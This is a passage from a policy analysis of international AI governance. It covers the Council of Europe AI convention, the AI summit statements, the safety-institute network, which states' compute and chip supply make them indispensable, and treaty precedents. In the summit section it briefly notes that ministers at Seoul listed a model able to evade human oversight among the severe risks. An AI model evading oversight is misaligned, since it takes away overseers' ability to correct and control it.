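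Disputes over how to divide gains can become easier to settle with more members. Two rivals may each refuse a deal that helps the other more, but with twenty states, a loss relative to one can be offset by a gain relative to another. More members also bring more things to trade. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of environmental talks, where rich countries often link their own goals to the development and technology that poorer countries want. A similar bargain in AI might exchange affordable computing for inspections or rules on published models, and it would have to include the poorer countries.

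Their guidance therefore favours a small group for limits on frontier AI training, which create a strong temptation to cheat, and a large group for sharing out computing power and access, which is a distribution problem. A single body that tries to do both will have the wrong membership for one of them.

Research on existing treaties hasn't settled whether smaller groups agree on more. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual trade-off between depth and participation too simple, because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when states first negotiate a trade agreement, because a large group wants more varied things, but they expect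 no trade-off in follow-up agreements. Most AI agreements are first attempts, so on this view they should show the trade-off fairly clearly.

The depth of an agreement is also hard to measure. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes the depth written into an agreement from the depth visible in members' behaviour, and warns that the two may differ greatly. Nearly all the evidence on AI agreements concerns written depth.

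### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the best available test, because it is a treaty and its drafters shared a commitment to human rights and democracy, at least on paper. Negotiations began in 2022, in a committee the organisation had created for the purpose. It had expelled Russia that March over the invasion of Ukraine. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding* lists all 46 member states as participants, along with the EU and eleven other countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations also took part. The Council of Europe describes those from companies, civil society and universities as observers, so governments made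 the decisions. Brazil, China, India and Korea did not take part.

An early draft, published in January 2023, covered public and private organisations. The final text, adopted in May 2024, applies in full only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations directly or by taking other measures it considers appropriate. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

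Press reports from the talks attributed the weaker rule on companies mainly to the United States, with some support from Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Each side's position matched its own law. The EU was finishing an AI Act that would regulate companies, so the wider scope would have required little more of it. The United States had no comparable federal law and would have needed Congress to pass one.

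The security exemption had broader support. The EU's own AI Act also leaves out military and national-security uses, and the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit.

Drafters thus accepted a weaker text to keep one powerful state in, as Downs and his co-authors would predict. The drafters gained little by this, since the United States has signed but not ratified.

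The compromise also resembles Gilligan's solution, since each government can choose a different duty towards companies. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records three of these choices. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, without specifying them. The EU said it would meet the obligation by enforcing its AI Act, which it had already passed, so on this point the treaty adds almost nothing to what European companies must do.

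In Gilligan's model, though, states bargain over each duty, and one state cuts more because another has agreed to cut something. Under the convention, each government chooses its own duty regarding companies and owes the others nothing in return. Different duties can produce a deep agreement only if governments negotiate them together.

The convention's 21 signatories are the EU, 15 European countries outside it, including Britain, Switzerland and San Marino, and five countries outside Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). A Council of Europe leaflet counts every G7 member among the signatories, which is true only because the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy. Of the eleven non-European and observer states that helped draft the convention, six have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

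The convention isn't in force. It takes effect three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification, still the only one, counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. Even if four more governments had ratified at the start of December 2026, the convention would not have bound anyone before April 2027.

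Defenders of like-minded groups could object that 57 countries is not a small group, and that one the size of the G7 would have done better. The EU offers some support for this, since its 27 members agreed in the same years on an AI Act with fines for companies. But the EU can pass laws by a qualified majority and has courts to enforce them, which no other group of states can match, so its success may owe more to those institutions than to its size. The G7 would also have had the same disagreement about companies, because its members include the United States and three EU states.

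Shared values were a poor guide to agreement on this point. Norway and the United States are both democracies, but they differ greatly in how far they want governments to control private business. In the models, agreement depends on how close states' preferences are on the rule they are negotiating. A group chosen for its political system can be as divided on that rule as a random selection of rich countries.

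### Four summit statements

The AI summits look like a natural test, because the number of signatories tripled in just over two years.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Refused | Most specific commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country present | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
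| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States and Britain | Share knowledge about AI's effects on jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Neither the United States, Britain nor China | Voluntary projects for sharing AI tools and expertise |

At Bletchley, governments including China recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ministers at Seoul were more specific, giving examples of possible severe risks, such as a model that helped terrorists to make a chemical or biological weapon or that could evade human oversight. They also promised to work on thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds and dealt mostly with access, sustainability and work. The New Delhi declaration was even more general.

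The commitments became vaguer as the group grew. But Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of signatories, and China didn't sign the more specific of the two texts. This suggests that the group's composition mattered more than its size, although it is a single comparison and China never explained in detail why it didn't sign.

The change after Seoul also has other causes. France and India wanted their summits to be about opportunity and inclusion, and would probably have played down catastrophic risk even with only thirty guests. Between Seoul and Paris, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, and the American government lost interest in international safety rules. Comparing the number of signatories with how specific the summit statements were therefore doesn't separate the effect of group size from these other causes.

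The Paris summit also shows that a vague text doesn't guarantee signatures. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Because Britain wanted more from the statement and the United States wanted less international rule-making, weakening it further could have won back only the Americans. A year later in New Delhi, both governments endorsed a non-binding text.

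The Bletchley summit allows a better comparison, because a larger and a smaller group reached agreements there under the same host in the same week. On the first day, all 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. On the second, ten countries and the EU, without China, India or Brazil, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test models before and after release. The smaller group's plan was more practical, and the British and American institutes later put part of it into practice through joint tests. However, Britain had picked those ten governments because it expected them to agree. The episode supports using a small group to arrange tests, but it doesn't show that the same group would have agreed to block a model that failed one.

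### Ten testing institutes

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of that smaller group. At the Seoul summit, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on safety science. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Two of those countries, Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU.

Its work is narrow, and a forum of 193 delegations could hardly have done it. In the first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1, to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in method changed the scores, which matters a great deal if one country's regulator is ever to rely on another's test. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and are harder to test consistently.

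The network's success is weak evidence that a smaller group can agree on deeper commitments, however. No government gave up anything to join, and the institutes can't make a company submit a model or act on the results. When the Trump administration turned away from "safety" in 2025, the American institute and later the network changed their names, and the technical work continued. A network that required more of its members would probably not have survived the change of government.

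The network could also admit many more members, by the reasoning of Koremenos and colleagues. They treat agreements on common standards as the typical case for open membership, because nobody gains by cheating and everyone benefits when more people use the same method. If a Chinese institute used the network's tests, the results would become more useful to all the other institutes. Governments have security reasons for keeping some tests secret, particularly those on weapons and hacking, but the network could share its methods for measuring accuracy in different languages with almost anyone.

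### What would settle it

One convention, four summit statements and a technical network are too few to establish a general rule. The convention shows that democracies left to themselves do not always reach demanding agreements. The cases are consistent with the claim that a few willing governments can organise practical work faster than a large conference can. They do not show whether a small group would accept burdensome limits on frontier AI, because no group of any size has yet adopted such limits by treaty.

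A fair test would give the same draft to groups of different sizes. For example, governments could negotiate a duty to report serious AI incidents among the network's members, then in a wider forum, and publish both versions. If the wider group removed the reporting deadline or the list of what counts as serious, the trade-off would be real. If it kept them and gave poorer countries longer to comply, Gilligan would be right. Drafting records would also help, because they show which government asked for each cut and whether it later signed.

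States' behaviour after ratification would be even better evidence, and Switzerland may be the first useful case. It isn't bound by the EU's AI Act and has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government announced that it would ratify the Council of Europe convention and amend Swiss law to comply, with a draft due by the end of 2026. A fair measure of the convention's depth is how much of that draft the government would not have proposed otherwise.

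## Which states could undo an agreement by staying out

Supporters of starting with a few key states need to say which ones, but published lists differ, most visibly over India and Russia. This is partly a result of treating AI governance as a single project, when a state can be essential to one agreement on AI and almost irrelevant to another.

A state undoes an agreement by staying out if its companies or citizens can keep doing, on a scale that matters, what the members have agreed to stop. It also does so if it has something the members need and can't get elsewhere. If any other state stays out, the agreement still works but covers fewer people or carries less authority.

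### Four purposes

An agreement to limit the training of frontier AI models needs to include every country where a company could otherwise continue training them. For now there are few such countries, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Members might also try to prevent training in a country outside the agreement by refusing to sell it chips. They would then need the countries that make the chips, and those that supply the machines and materials for making them.

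Preventing misuse of widely available models depends first on the countries whose companies publish them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none", because other people can retrain it for malicious purposes and the developer can't see how they use it. One publisher outside the agreement could therefore supply criminals in every member state. After publication, prevention falls to police forces, banks and hospitals wherever the attackers and victims are. For example, the Panel says safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch a scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money services and local languages.

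Shared scientific evidence gets worse with each state that stays out, but it rarely becomes useless. The Panel cites American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect, so anyone relying on the American figures alone would have misjudged the effect in Denmark. Scientists can also take part when their governments object. Two Americans sit on the Panel, although the United States voted against appointing its members.

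When companies hold the evidence, it is harder for other states to make up for a government that stays out of an agreement. According to the Panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so those two governments are best placed to demand more data.

Sharing the benefits of AI requires someone with computing power, models, skills or money to give. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel advised countries in a November brief that they can use existing systems, build their own, or adapt open-weight models with rented computing power and local data. If that is right, one supplier can often replace another, and no single recipient's absence stops the rest from benefiting.

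### Computing power and models

| Measure | United States | China | All others | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Clusters that nobody has reported |
| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022, estimated in October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Chips that customs records fail to trace |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | How capable each model is and how many people use it |

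The first and third rows are the Panel's figures. The 75 and 15 per cent figures match May 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, so they are about a year and a half old. They also rest on a partial sample. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the dataset, estimates that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but that the split between countries was broadly representative. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses little.

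The second row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is the most recent. It implies that countries other than the United States and China together have more AI computing power than China does, which slightly weakens the case for an agreement between only those two.

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that compares chips with Nvidia's H100, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China had about two million, or 12 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's share would be roughly 10 per cent at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 17 per cent at the high end. China is a distant second to the United States in either case, but inspectors would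 struggle to enforce a limit on a stock that might be nearly twice as large as they thought.

The chips in a country may also belong to foreign companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. When one of them builds in the Gulf, the chips count towards the host country's share, but the US government can still give the company orders. A country's share also doesn't show how much frontier training happens there. Epoch AI has found that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of all AI computing power, although their share is growing.

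Counts of models are even cruder. Stanford's figures for 2025, from an earlier snapshot, are 50 for the United States, 30 for China and five for Korea. They come from a hand-picked list of models that were advanced, historically significant or highly cited, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. In March 2026 the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But Anthropic announced Mythos the following month and did not release it publicly, so a comparison of public models probably understates the American lead.

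China is strongest in open-weight models. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Chinese strategy of getting cheap, open models adopted worldwide, including by American companies. In September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States needed more open models of its own to compete. Download counts are a poor measure of each country's influence through open models, because one copy may serve a million people while another goes unused.

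### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan prints their extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other factories, mostly Korean, stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package.

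The UN's Scientific Panel reports that ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each have at least 80 per cent of the world market for their step in the chip supply chain. The three largest makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) together have more than 60 per cent of theirs. These shares don't show how long a buyer could manage on its stockpile or which governments have legal control over sales. American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so the US government has a say in what the Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies sell to China.

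### China

China's weak point is its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A teardown of the previous year's best Huawei chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Korea. But China's dependence on foreign technology is shrinking. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them.

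A coalition that controlled the chip supply could keep China behind, but it probably couldn't enforce a cap on frontier training without China's consent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American centre, but if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Huawei's less mature software might slow the job, but not enough to matter to a treaty.

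The United States could also undo the coalition's work by issuing export licences for AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On the estimates above, the sale would more than double China's computing power.

China's absence would be just as damaging to an agreement on misuse, because members couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. The United States also accuses China of extracting capabilities from American systems. If this is true, the capabilities of closed American models could still end up in open ones.

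China's absence would harm benefit-sharing less than its importance suggests, because anyone could still download the models that Chinese companies have already published. Members would lose China's funding, its training programmes and any promise to keep publishing models.

China has said it wants a UN-centred system and an end to restrictions on chips. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Yet the next day Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. Beijing would probably need little persuading to join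 an agreement on evidence. It would be much harder to persuade it to accept a limit on training, which could keep China in second place.

### The Republic of Korea

The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China badly needs. The third is Micron of the United States. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own 2028 supply would raise it to about 11 per cent.

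By the same rough calculation, Huawei's output could rise about tenfold if Korea stayed outside a chip coalition and sold freely, although Huawei's slower processors would still keep it far behind. That would seriously damage a strategy of withholding chips. An agreement that included both the United States and China would rely on Korea much less, because it would mainly involve inspecting data centres.

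Korea also makes its own models. Four of its five notable models in 2025 came from LG's research laboratory, which publishes the weights of some of its models. Developers have proposed a data centre in the south-west that could use up to three gigawatts and cost as much as $35 billion. The government says it wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. An agreement on misuse would therefore require Korea to restrain companies it is trying to promote.

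Korea seems unlikely to refuse an agreement that its American ally supports. Its choice is harder to predict if the agreement is designed to isolate China, where Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories. Korea has tried to be useful to several camps, hosting the 2024 Seoul summit and agreeing to co-chair the next UN Dialogue. It might sign such an agreement and then enforce it reluctantly, which could do nearly as much harm as staying out.

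### India

India's many AI users matter more to AI companies than to an agreement's survival. Sam Altman said in 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market. Indian engineers also design chips and build software for many of the leading American companies. But an engineer in Bangalore who works for Google must already follow Google's rules, and Google must follow American law, whether or not India joins an agreement.

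This could change if more talent and computing power stay in India. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. The Indian conglomerate Reliance plans to open a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat in 2027. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly fourteen times that of Huawei's centre at Horinger. If the United States and China capped training at home, it would be an obvious place for developers to train instead. But the chips would come from Nvidia, so the United States could attach conditions to their sale, provided it did so before they were delivered.

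At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a "Global AI Compact" based on transparency, human control and safety by design. *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, an article in a journal of Moscow's RUDN University, notes that several developing countries supported the idea. India therefore already has a proposal that could compete with any agreement other states draft.

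India's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some idea of what might happen if it stayed out of an AI agreement. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The treaty survived and nearly every other state joined, but it could not constrain India, and Pakistan later built weapons too. An AI agreement might survive India's absence in the same way for as long as no one in India could train a frontier model.

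India's absence would do more harm to the two less restrictive purposes. The UN's Scientific Panel describes an Indian programme in which AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients. Other developing countries can use that lesson more readily than results from an American hospital.

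### Brazil

Brazil has no frontier developer and makes none of the scarce parts of an AI chip. Its mostly renewable electricity attracts data-centre builders, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists it among countries with gigawatt-scale plans. But the forecast puts the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and Europe at only about 11 per cent of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. Brazil would be competing for part of that with the Gulf, India, Korea and Canada.

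Brazil's regulation matters more. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that, like the EU's AI Act, places heavier duties on riskier systems. Other Latin American governments may find a Brazilian law easier to copy than the EU's. Brazil's market of more than 200 million people would also give foreign companies a reason to comply, at least for the products they sell there.

Brazil presided over the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 documents from the G20 and three regional forums and concluded that power in AI governance increasingly comes from convening the discussion. This strengthens the case for Brazil and India, but it is easy to overstate. A host can bring rivals into the same room and influence the agenda, but another host can usually do the same a year later, whereas no one can replace TSMC that quickly.

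Brazil's refusal would not undo any of the four agreements, but its absence would matter most for the one on sharing benefits. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. If Brazil and India both rejected the terms of that agreement, donors could still send computing power to Senegal or Peru. But the agreement would look like charity designed by the donors, and smaller governments would have less bargaining power without the two large ones.

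### Russia

Russia has many data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, but the number of buildings is weak evidence of how many AI chips it has. Western sanctions have made it hard for Russia to buy advanced chips since 2022, and it does not appear among the leading producers of notable models. For now, the other two powers could limit frontier training without it.

Russia's participation matters most for limiting cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused over $10 billion in damage, according to American officials. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers didn't need frontier AI, and someone planning another attack today could download a capable model for free. Russia's constitution also forbids the extradition of its citizens, so a misuse agreement without Russia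 would leave a refuge for hackers.

It is less clear that Russia's signature would close that refuge. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Without inspections, a Russian promise about cyber operations might change very little.

In December 2024, Russia voted with Belarus and North Korea against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 states supported. Most AI agreements exclude military uses, so Russia's absence from them would not change how its army uses AI. On civilian AI, Russia stresses replacing imports and "digital sovereignty", meaning state control over critical digital assets and technologies. *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation* presents BRICS as aiming to align general principles without creating a regulator above its members.

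Russia can obstruct agreements mostly from inside organisations. In March 2024 its veto in the UN Security Council ended the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN that October. If an AI body decides by consensus, admitting Russia could do more harm than leaving it out. For a misuse agreement, it may be better to let Russia join under voting rules that prevent any one member from blocking an investigation.

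### Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the Gulf states

Taiwan matters more to frontier AI than any of the five states above except China. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and also does the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains. Its US expansion began operating only in 2025. Most states do not recognise Taiwan, so its membership is a legal problem, but its government can regulate TSMC's exports without signing a treaty. Even then, enforcement is imperfect, since processors made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's chips.

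If a blockade or war stopped Taiwan's factories, China would suffer as well as the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. An AI agreement would be unlikely to survive either a blockade or a war.

The Netherlands could undermine an agreement more slowly, by letting China buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects that without them, China's leading chipmaker will remain at roughly the level of chips that TSMC sold in 2020 until at least the end of the decade. If the Dutch began selling the machines, Chinese factories would need years to install them and learn to use them well, whereas Korean memory could make a difference within months. So if a coalition depends on denying China chips, a Dutch withdrawal would give the other members time to respond, while a Korean one might not.

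Japan makes most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips and nearly all the machines that apply them for ASML's process. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays, even though the two countries are friendly. An agreement that relied on the supply chain would have to survive similar disputes among its members.

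The Gulf states control energy, money and sites. G42, a company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, and several American firms plan a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with about thirty times the power of the Horinger centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there. It estimates that an eighteen-month delay caused by war in the Middle East would drop the Emirates to fourth.

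American companies and American chips dominate these Gulf projects, so an agreement that included the United States could restrict them through export licences. Licences are less effective once the chips are installed, because the host government controls the electricity, the land and the police. It could let a tenant ignore a limit, or even seize the site itself. An agreement on AI training could begin without the Gulf states, but it would need them before the largest campuses opened.

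### Which purpose needs which states

| Purpose | Indispensable now | Costly to lose | Likely additions as training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit frontier training | United States, China; also Taiwan, Korea, the Netherlands and Japan if members rely on withholding chips | Gulf states, India | Gulf states, India, Korea as a host, then any state with a large data centre |
| Prevent misuse of available models | United States, China | Russia; smaller publishers such as France, Korea and the Emirates | Every state whose companies can train and publish a dangerous model |
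| Build shared evidence | None | United States and China most; then India, Brazil, Korea and Russia | States with new developers, whose test results others will need |
| Share benefits | No single state, but either the United States or China | India, Brazil, Japan, Gulf states | More states with models and skills to give |

Brazil and Russia are not indispensable to any of the four purposes, and India isn't yet. Korea is indispensable only to a strategy of withholding chips. China is essential to the two restrictive purposes and hard to replace in the other two.

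These lists will grow if training the same model gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ operations to produce. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a ninety-day training run needs about 32,000 chips. At 2025 prices, those cost about $1 billion. If better methods cut the computing required by two-thirds each year, the same run would need only about 1,200 chips after three years, worth less than $40 million. Medium-sized companies and many governments could afford that.

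The two-thirds figure is an assumption, but large savings do occur. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), largely because its developers removed duplicate and low-quality training data. Several benchmarks are not a full comparison, and a smaller model doesn't always cost proportionately less to train. Still, many more countries can get better data than can get large numbers of Nvidia chips.

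Cheaper training might not let more countries reach the frontier. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the leaders can spend their share of the increase on larger models. If governments care most about the most capable model, the United States and China could for years be the only countries whose participation is essential. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, they would need more and more countries to join as training a model with that ability became cheaper, even after the leading models had surpassed it. An agreement against that danger would have to start with a few states and admit others before they could train such a model, or use the time until then to strengthen defences that don't depend on controlling who trains one.

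If training became cheaper, more countries would have models worth sharing. More states would then be useful members of an agreement to share AI's benefits, but each supplier would be easier to replace. Countries such as Brazil or Kenya would therefore have less reason to fear an American or Chinese threat to cut off access.

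## Whether states left out join later or build rival bodies

Starting with a few states and adding others later works only if the others want to join. Supporters of starting small expect them to, because members will have something outsiders lack. Critics expect outsiders to distrust rules they had no part in writing and to set up their own bodies. Adan, the GovAI author who argued for including developing countries early, cites three earlier international agreements from outside AI. One supports her opponents' view and two support hers. A fourth case, the two conventions on cybercrime, is the clearest example of rivalry.

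| Agreement | Who negotiated it first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum corporate tax | OECD and G20 members, joined from 2016 by dozens of others | 136 of 140 countries and territories agreed in October 2021 |
| Multilateral Agreement on Investment | 29 OECD members, from 1995 | France withdrew and the talks ended in 1998 |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | Ten countries and the EU, 2008–2010 | 31 states and the EU signed, but only Japan ratified |
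| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Council of Europe members with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, 1997–2001 | About 80 states had joined by late 2025, but the UN had adopted a second convention in 2024 |

Four cases picked by people making an argument can't show how often small groups grow. They can show what made outsiders join or refuse.

### A tax that was hard to escape

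Adan presents the 2021 tax deal as an example of a policy that the OECD and the G20 discussed first and more than 130 countries later accepted. Under the deal, large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. The four countries that refused were Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

The 15 per cent global minimum tax spread because countries that apply it can collect what others leave untaxed. Suppose a German company has a subsidiary in Bermuda that makes €100 million and pays no tax there. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings, Germany can collect €15 million from the parent company. If Germany didn't, other countries where the company operates could collect it instead. Once enough large economies apply these rules, Bermuda can't attract the company by charging nothing, so it has reason to collect the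 €15 million itself. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent corporate tax in 2025.

A tax haven that stays out therefore loses money and gains little. AI agreements have no similar penalty. If Brazil refused to require safety tests for AI models, no other government would collect revenue that Brazil could have had. The closest equivalent would be a rule that members buy AI products only from states that meet their standards, but that would hurt only states with AI products to sell.

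The tax deal is also a poor example of exclusion, because the OECD opened its tax forum to non-members in 2016, several years before the detailed talks on a minimum rate. Most of the countries described as joining later were already members of the forum when governments wrote the rules, though many complained that membership gave them little influence.

That complaint led to rival talks anyway. In November 2023 a UN committee voted by 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention, which African governments had proposed and most OECD members opposed. Many of the 125 had accepted the OECD deal two years earlier. Negotiators are due to finish the UN text in 2027. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025, and it has also pulled back from the OECD deal. In January 2026 the forum's members agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules for collecting the tax abroad.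 The United States could change terms that other countries had already accepted because it was powerful enough to threaten retaliation.

### Two agreements that failed from within

The histories of the investment and counterfeiting agreements do not fit well with Adan's claim that both "seemingly faltered" because exclusion caused mistrust among the countries left out.

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have given foreign investors strong legal rights, including the right to take a government to international arbitration. OECD members planned to finish the text before inviting other states to join. Brazil and seven other non-members had observer status. After a draft leaked in 1997, hundreds of campaign groups organised against it, many of them in rich countries.

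By then the negotiators were already divided by several disputes, none of which involved a developing country. France and Canada wanted to protect their film and music industries. European governments objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. Governments asked for so many exceptions that the lists ran to hundreds of pages, and business groups lost interest in what was left. France pulled out in October 1998.

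Exclusion did play some part. The French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, wanted any new talks to take place in a forum that included developing countries, and suggested the WTO. But many developing countries there opposed negotiating on investment at all, and the WTO dropped the subject from its trade round in 2004. The excluded countries had objected to the substance of the rules, so inviting them earlier would probably have brought the same disagreement into the original talks.

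The sponsors of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement deliberately excluded other countries. They wanted tougher enforcement of patents, trademarks and copyright than they could get in the WTO or the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries could resist. Brazil, China and India took no part in the talks, and India and China criticised the agreement at the WTO in 2010.

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement failed because of opposition in Europe. Tens of thousands of people protested in early 2012, mostly because they feared it would lead to policing of the internet, and in July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. The agreement got only one of the six ratifications it needed. The secrecy of the talks had made the public suspicious, and the small number of negotiating parties made it easier to keep the drafts secret. Excluding other states may therefore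 have contributed indirectly to the failure, but the mistrust that defeated the agreement came from the members' own citizens.

Outsiders built no rival to either agreement, and had no need to, since neither took effect. The main lesson for AI is that parliaments in like-minded states may reject what their own governments negotiate. The two failures offer little evidence of how Indonesia or Nigeria would respond to an agreement on frontier AI that worked.

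### Two conventions on cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, requires members to outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another's police obtain electronic evidence. Any state can ask to join, but the existing parties must agree to invite it.

Russia never signed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It objected above all to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, as long as someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents. Russia considered this a breach of sovereignty. In 2019 it won a vote in the UN General Assembly, by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a second convention. The Assembly adopted that convention in December 2024, and more than 60 signatories, including China, Russia and the EU but not the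 United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 ratifications.

Russia hadn't been excluded, so this case only resembles the rivalry that critics of small groups predict. It had belonged to the Council of Europe since 1996 and was a member throughout the drafting. Russia rejected the convention because of what was in it, and had enough diplomatic influence to start another.

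India fits the critics' account better. Indian officials have often explained their refusal to join the Budapest Convention by saying that India had no part in writing it. Brazil once made a similar complaint, but it joined in 2022. Both countries had been left out of the drafting, so exclusion alone doesn't explain why only Brazil joined.

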